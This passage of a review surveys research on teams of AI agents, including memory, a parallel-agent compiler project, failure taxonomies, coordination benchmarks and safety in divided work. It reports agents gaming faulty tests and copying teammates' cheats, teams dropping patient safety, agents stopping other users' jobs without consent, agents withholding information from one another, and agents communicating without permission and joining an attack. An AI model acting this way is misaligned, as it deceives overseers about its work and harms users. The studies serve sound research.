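Early tasks count more, because the first task's score appears in every running average and the last task's in only one. With 100 tasks, the first 50 carry 84% of the weight, although experience should help most in the last 50. A plain average of the combined scores gives a weaker result. Memory helped in nine of the 12 cases, by 0.4 to 4.8 points, and hurt in three, by 0.7 to 1.2 points.

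The one case the study counts as a failure may be its best example of learning. With memory, Qwen3-next-80B scored 4.4 points higher on research tasks by the plain average but 0.6 lower by the weighted one, which suggests that memory hurt the team at first and helped it later. On the same tasks, memory raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's weighted average by 0.8 points but lowered its plain average by 1.2, so the early advantage apparently faded.

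Wu and colleagues also tested the memory system with teams of different sizes, including a single agent, on 16 research tasks. The scores for results, excluding those for communication, are the most relevant here.

| Model | One agent | Seven agents | Tokens used by seven, compared with one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.1 | 78.2 | 6.4 times |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 72.1 | 73.3 | 6.7 times |
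| Qwen3-next-80B | 61.0 | 75.7 | 6.2 times |
| Qwen3-32B | 72.3 | 71.7 | 5.0 times |

Adding six agents made almost no difference to the results for three of the four models. Qwen3-next-80B improved a lot, but it started well behind the others, and the extra agents gave it several times as many tokens to work with. Sixteen tasks are also too few to make differences of a point or two reliable.

On coding tasks, separate memories did slightly better than a shared one (49.4 against 48.6 on the main measure). The researchers suggest that lessons from one role don't suit another. For example, an agent that tests code may get little from a planning agent's notes.

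### Sixteen agents and one compiler

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, published in February 2026 by Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, describes one of the largest projects by a team of agents. Sixteen copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a processor can run. They produced 100,000 lines of code over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of just under $20,000. The compiler can build a working version of the Linux operating system for three types of processor, and it passes 99% of most compiler test suites.

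The agents had no orchestrator and hardly communicated. Each one claimed a task by adding a text file to a shared folder, worked on its own copy of the code, and merged its changes with the other agents'. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control software made the second agent choose a different one. Some agents had permanent roles, such as removing duplicate code or writing documentation.

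The agents wrote all of the compiler's code, but Carlini put a great deal of work into the tests. While hundreds of separate tests were failing, each agent could work on a different one. When the team moved on to compiling Linux, which is effectively one giant test, all 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini had to recognize the problem and find a new way to divide the work. He used GCC, an established compiler, to build most of Linux and left the agents' compiler only a random selection of files, so that different agents ran into different bugs.

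The compiler also has serious limits. It relies on GCC for one step in starting Linux on ordinary PC processors, and the programs it produces run slower than those GCC produces with all its optimizations turned off. Near the end of the project, new features often broke old ones, and Carlini tried hard to fix several of the remaining problems but did not fully succeed. According to Willison's *The Claude C Compiler*, the compiler expert Chris Lattner was generally impressed with the code and compared it to a competent textbook implementation.

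Carlini reports no single-agent baseline. Earlier Claude models had done worse on the same project, but that compares models, not a team with a single agent. One copy of Opus 4.6 with the same tests and $20,000 might have produced a similar compiler, though it would have needed about 32 weeks if all 16 agents were busy for the whole two weeks. The project is therefore good evidence that a team can finish a huge job quickly, but no evidence that it can finish one that a single agent couldn't.

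### The argument among developers

In June 2025, the coding-agent company Cognition had advised developers against this kind of parallel work in *Don't Build Multi-Agents*. It argued that every action involves unstated decisions, such as which style to follow or how to treat an unusual case, and that agents that can't see each other's work will make these decisions differently and produce parts that don't fit together. In its example, two agents built mismatched parts for a copy of the game Flappy Bird. Cognition recommended defaulting to a single agent that does everything in order and keeps one continuous history.

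jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025) adds a reason that anticipates the results on split puzzles. A good colleague keeps track of what the other person knows, what they have misunderstood and what they need to hear, and models could not yet do this well enough. If that is right, better models will make better teammates, as GPT-5's small loss on the puzzles suggests.

A competitor, Cosine, replied that the Flappy Bird example was a straw man. Cosine's *You Should Build Multi-Agents* argues that a well-designed team has a lead agent that assigns the parts and fits them together, and cites Cosine's own product and Anthropic's research system as proof. The developer Simon Willison, who had been skeptical of such systems, wrote that month that he had changed his mind after reading Anthropic's description (Willison (2025), in *Anthropic*).

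But the agents in Anthropic's system mostly read, and Cognition was worried about agents that write. Agents searching for information can return useful facts even if they make different assumptions, but code written under different assumptions may not work together. Anthropic says that most coding has less work that can be done in parallel than research does, and that agents are not yet good at coordinating in real time. In Kim and colleagues' tests, no kind of team beat a single agent at fixing software bugs.

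Cognition has since partly changed its position. Ten months after the original advice, Yan (2026) reports in *Multi-Agents* that the company now uses teams in which several agents contribute ideas but only one makes changes. Yan says that groups of agents writing in parallel still see little practical use.

Carlini's agents did write code in parallel, two months before Yan's article. They could work this way because a compiler has an unusually clear specification, and failing tests showed when one agent's change had broken another's work. Tests can't show that two halves of a game look like they came from different games.

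## How teams of agents fail

When Carlini's 16 agents overwrote each other's fixes, one person who knew the project could see why. But comparing failures across many teams requires a common list of what can go wrong. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) provides such a list, based on 1,642 records of teams at work in seven frameworks. Some frameworks, such as ChatDev and MetaGPT, imitate a software company, with agents that play programmers and testers. Others solve mathematics problems or operate simulated apps. The models used, such as GPT-4o, are now old.

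Experts read 150 of the records and refined the definitions until they agreed on the labels, with a final agreement score of 0.88, where 1 is perfect. A language model then labeled the full set, and its agreement with the experts was 0.77. One run can contain several failures, so the percentages are shares of all the failures found, not of runs.

| Group | Share | Types |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Repeating finished steps (15.7%), not knowing when to stop (12.4%), disobeying the task's requirements (11.8%), losing conversation history (2.8%), leaving an assigned role (1.5%) |
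| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | Acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), not asking for clarification (6.8%), restarting the conversation (2.2%), ignoring another agent's input (1.9%), withholding information (0.8%) |
| Checking | 23.5% | Checking wrongly (9.1%), checking too little or not at all (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

In one run, a supervisor agent asks a phone agent to look up some contact information and tells it to log in with the user's email address. The phone agent reads in the app's documentation that the username has to be a phone number, but it tries the email address anyway without telling the supervisor. The login fails, the supervisor doesn't ask what the app requires, and the agents never get in. A single message from either agent about the username could have saved the task.

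Withholding information and ignoring another agent's input are what most people would picture as bad teamwork, but together they make up less than 3% of the failures. The most common types, such as repeating a finished step or disobeying the task's requirements, can also happen to an agent working alone. Without single-agent runs labeled in the same way, we can't tell how many of these failures are caused by working in a team.

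Even in the middle group, most failures have causes other than one agent misunderstanding another. *ToMAS* (Ishfaq and Melo, 2026) examined 242 runs labelled with failures from that group and found only 39 in which one agent had clearly misjudged what another knew or intended. It had already excluded another 258 runs because the assistant's only partner was a program that executed its code. The criteria were strict, and 217 of the 242 runs came from MetaGPT, so the true share could be higher in other frameworks.

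### The same failures in newer models

Studies from 2026 find many of the same types of failure with stronger models. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the list to agents that carry out investigations. Incorrect checking best distinguished failed runs from successful ones. It appeared in 66% of Gemini 3 Flash's failed runs and 14% of its successful ones, and in 83% and 43% of Kimi K2's runs, respectively. Part of that gap follows from the definitions, because an agent that approves a wrong answer has both failed and checked incorrectly.

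*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes three failures by teams of agents that forecast the outcomes of prediction markets. In one, criticism from the other agents weakened a correct minority view. In another, the later agents in a chain gave a confident forecast without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. In the third, the agents settled on a midpoint, much as the teams in the lunar-lander exercise diluted the expert's ranking by averaging it with the others.

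These studies don't show whether the proportions have changed, because they used different tasks and frameworks. *MAESTRO* (2026) found that each model has its own pattern of failures. It also found that AI judges can disagree about why a run failed even when they get the same answer and the same definitions, so the proportions can also depend on who or what labels the failures.

### Acting at the same moment

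*Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026) introduces ALEM, a survival game that avoids the problem of labeling by recording every success. Three agents explore, gather materials, make tools and fight monsters. Some targets need more than one agent. In a synchronous task, two or three agents have to act on the same target in the same turn. In a handover, one agent starts the job and another has to finish it within a short time.

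The agents also have specialties. On the hardest setting, a specialist always succeeds at its own kind of work, while other agents succeed at it 10% of the time. The agents can message each other and keep private notes, and they receive the game's rules in writing.

Teams of 13 different models earned about 6% of the available reward on average. The table shows results for the hardest setting, separately for ordinary tasks and tasks that require coordination.

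| Team | Ordinary tasks | Coordination tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.8% | 17.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.8% | 4.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 7.3% | 8.8% |
| Agents trained for 100 million steps | 12.2% | 5.6% |
| Agents trained for a billion steps | 13.6% | 17.6% |
| Three of the researchers, one session | 24.4% | 18.9% |

The trained agents learned the game from scratch by reinforcement learning. Gemini matched the best of them on coordination without any practice, although it had the advantage of written rules. The researchers also played the game themselves and beat Gemini clearly on the ordinary tasks but barely on coordination, though they played only 455 of the 10,000 possible turns.

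GPT-5.4 ranked second to Gemini among the language models on ordinary tasks but did worse on coordination than Gemma models that run on a single machine. Its agents traded materials more often than any other team's, 48.9 times per evaluation compared with 29.3 for Gemini's. Agents can trade at any time, but a synchronous task requires them to agree on a target, get into position and act together, and GPT-5.4's trades didn't help with that. On the strictest synchronous tasks, Gemini earned 18% of the reward and no other language model earned more than 9%.

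Messages made the largest difference. Without them, Gemini's coordination score fell from 17.5% to 5.3%, while its score on ordinary tasks fell only from 13.8% to 11.6%. Gemini also used its messages better than Gemma did, since 35.7% of Gemini's messages dealt with timing, compared with 21.7% of Gemma's. Tessera and colleagues didn't analyze GPT-5.4's messages this way, so although their results show that competence was not enough, they don't show exactly what GPT-5.4 lacked.

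Adding a better player doesn't fix poor coordination. All six mixed-model teams did worse on coordination than the average for single-model teams of the same models, by 3.3 percentage points, although five of the six did better on ordinary tasks. Each comparison rests on 10 or 20 games, so the consistent direction is more convincing than the size of any one difference.

### Problems that nobody owns

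Agents in ALEM know which tasks they share, but software teams usually divide the work into parts, and a fault in the finished product may not belong to any one part. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied this by giving the same job to one Claude agent and to a team of nine, in which a manager divided the work among eight programmers. All the agents in a team ran on the same model, and the programmers could not message each other.

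One job was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment costs $4,000 and discharge $500. The program should catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000. Both are impossible at once. In the test group of 100 patients, 28 had sepsis, but the budget pays for treating only 14:

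$$14 \times 4000 + 86 \times 500 = 99{,}000.$$

A program that keeps to the budget therefore misses at least half of the cases, so the agents have to give up one goal. Teams gave up more safety than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest of the five models, the team's program caught a share of sepsis cases about 59 percentage points smaller than the single agent's program did. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and five or less for two weaker models. On a second job, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, and the others had gaps of 12 to 17. A model's results on one job are therefore a poor guide to how its teams will handle another.

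Srinivasan and colleagues suspected diffusion of responsibility, the effect psychologists see when bystanders each leave an emergency to someone else. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read every agent's record and mark whether any agent had run the whole program on real data, seen it harm patients, and then tried to fix it. The model also marked agents that passed the problem to someone else or explained it away. Each mark needed a supporting quotation, which matters because the model had access to the run's outcome, and this could have biased its marks.

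Any of a team's nine agents can test the whole program, but the Mythos Preview teams tested less often than a single agent did, noticed harm less often and were less likely to act on it.

Across all five models, a single agent's program caught 24.1 percentage points more sepsis cases. When Srinivasan and colleagues compared runs that were alike in testing, noticing and fixing, the difference shrank to 3.9 points. These behaviors therefore account for

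$$\frac{24.1-3.9}{24.1} \approx 84\%$$

of the gap. That is strong support for their explanation but not proof, because the researchers observed these behaviors and did not assign them. On the news job the same calculation accounts for only 16% of the gap. Team members noticed misinformation in just 7% of runs there, so there was seldom a known problem for anyone to ignore.

The researchers then changed how the teams worked. One change was to make one of the programmers a safety lead, who was responsible for making the whole program safe and could edit anyone's files. Another was to have the manager write a safety specification for everybody before dividing the work. The table gives the estimated gain over the unchanged team, in percentage points.

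| Change | Sepsis cases caught | Recommendations free of misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | +12.5 | +4.3 |
| Safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 |
| Safety specification | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| Lead and specification together | +31.8 | +8.5 |
| One agent instead of a team | +24.1 | +12.4 |

On the sepsis task, having a lead agent helped because that agent had to test the finished program and could repair it. The specification hardly changed how often agents tested, but it apparently made each programmer more cautious, which may be why having both helped more than having a lead alone.

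A group chat lets agents raise a problem without making any of them responsible for it. On the sepsis task, the chat closed most of the gap for Mythos Preview but made no difference for Opus 4.6, and its average gain could be due to chance. Reviews by other agents were also unreliable. On the news task, though, the lead agent alone did no better than the chat. The evidence supports using the lead and the specification together more than using either alone, and all of it comes from Claude models.

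### Copying a teammate's cheat

Chats and shared files also carry bad examples. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments in which 20,111 agents were given programming problems. In each problem, one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. Agents were instructed not to write code that targets the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

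In Vaid's experiments, agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Vaid then put them in teams of 4 or 16 with a file of everyone's previous submissions, each marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

A third of the agents cheated in the first round, when the file was still empty. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team's instructions rather than to being in a team. The sentence said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Agents working alone with that sentence in their instructions cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team members with an empty file but without the sentence cheated in 4 of 68.

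Approval made copying more likely. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when agents saw a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance. Although an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat copied it. Agents can still learn how to pass the test from a cheat left in the file, whatever its label. In another experiment, agents copied a cheat in 72 of 84 cases when it was presented as their own earlier attempt and in all 84 when it was presented as a teammate's, so the example seems to matter more than who set it.

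A warning in the chat from an honest teammate greatly reduced cheating if it came early enough. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, but 82% did when it was marked as accepted.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the latest code of six neighbors. One planted agent cheated in every round, and no submission was labeled. Over the next three rounds, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30%, but only to 12% when honest agents posted warnings. Agents with a cheating neighbor cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. When the networks moved to a second problem, no agents cheated.

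In smaller tests, the habit of cheating lasted longer. Among agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty file. When a new agent took over with only written notes, the figure was 39%. A drawback of keeping the full history is that it preserved the habit much better than notes did.

These rates apply only to problems that no honest agent can pass, and about 80% of the agents ran on one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Large groups can also coordinate on something nobody asked for. METR found that in July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents communicated without permission and about 700 joined an attack.

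### Agents that serve different people

The agents in each of these teams had the same owner. When agents have different owners, they may also have different goals. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) finds that some of the older failure types, such as losing a shared conversation history, don't arise between agents with separate owners, but new ones do, such as an agent never finding out that another has an ability it needs.

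*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one coordinator that served every user with teams in which each user had their own agent. It used 77 scenarios in four settings where users had something to share: a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a queue for merging code, and group orders or bookings. Teams did worse than the coordinator in every setting. These are the results for Claude Opus 5 in three of the settings.

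| Setting | Measure | Coordinator | Team with messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Value of finished jobs, compared with the best possible plan | 64% | 30% |
| Merge queue | Value of merged code, compared with the best possible plan | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic | Urgent patients seen in time, with the displaced patients rebooked | 84% | 71% |

In the computing-budget task, many agents did nothing. In teams of four, 66% of Claude Sonnet 5 agents ever took an action, but in teams of 16 only 10% did. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other people's jobs without consent several times per run. This usually went along with a higher total score, but users whose jobs were stopped would be unhappy.

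The clinic's agents often had the information they needed and still didn't book the patient. Sonnet 5's agents offered a waiting list or advice instead, and Opus 5's found a later day. Opus 5's teams did better without direct messages (81.0%) than with them (69.5%), though the teams without messages could still read shared patient notes. Adding three instructions, including one not to send urgent patients elsewhere, raised the team's success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%. That is higher than the coordinator's 84.3%, but the coordinator didn't get those instructions.

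The group orders failed because messages arrived too late. When a user asked for something specific, such as only a side dish, the request nearly always went out to the agent that placed the order. But when that agent paid, it had the request in its context window only 47% to 67% of the time, because the harness had not yet delivered the rest.

Paliskara and colleagues reran failed orders and blocked payment until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5's teams then honored the request in 73.1% of cases. Rerunning the same orders without changes gave 45.5%, so chance explains much of the recovery but not all of it. Letting only a designated lead pay gave 47.4%, barely more than the unchanged rerun. But in the computing setting, adding a lead improved the results at every team size, because those teams had lacked someone to set priorities.

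### Instructions, models and structure

The fixes help to sort the failures by cause. If new wording removes a failure, the instructions were at fault. This was true of the clinic's missed bookings, the first cheats in Vaid's teams and part of the failure in ALEM, where Gemma 4 31B earned 0.7% of the coordination reward when given only the ordinary rules of the game, and 8.8% when also given the rules and cues for coordination. When Cemri and colleagues improved the prompts in ChatDev, its success rate on a set of programming tasks rose from 25.0% to 34.4%. A redesigned workflow raised it to 40.6%, so wording wasn't the only weakness.

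The model is the likely cause of a failure when another model succeeds with the same instructions and the same team. This applies to GPT-5.4's low coordination score in ALEM and to copying an accepted cheat, which Claude Opus 5.5 never did. But these results don't show that one company's models are safe teammates in general. In a study by Hu and colleagues, cited by Vaid, Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

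*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) gives the clearest evidence for a structural cause. Nine copies of a model each chose where to send a request, and a group could complete at most eight jobs. Copies that see the same information tend to make the same choice, which leaves capacity unused. The researchers added a number to each agent's prompt and varied only whether the members of a group had the same number or different ones. GPT-5.6 Sol's groups completed 5.12 jobs on average with the same number and 7.25 with different numbers. Both conditions used the same set of prompts, grouped differently, and the agents chose the most popular option almost equally often in both.

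The undelivered messages are also a structural problem, since a better model or prompt can't use a message that hasn't arrived. Diffusion of responsibility is harder to classify. Each programmer followed its instructions by staying within its own part, and the division of work meant that no programmer had to look at the whole program. Telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety did not reliably fix this. Appointing a lead changed the structure as well as the wording of the prompts, because one agent was now responsible for the finished program.
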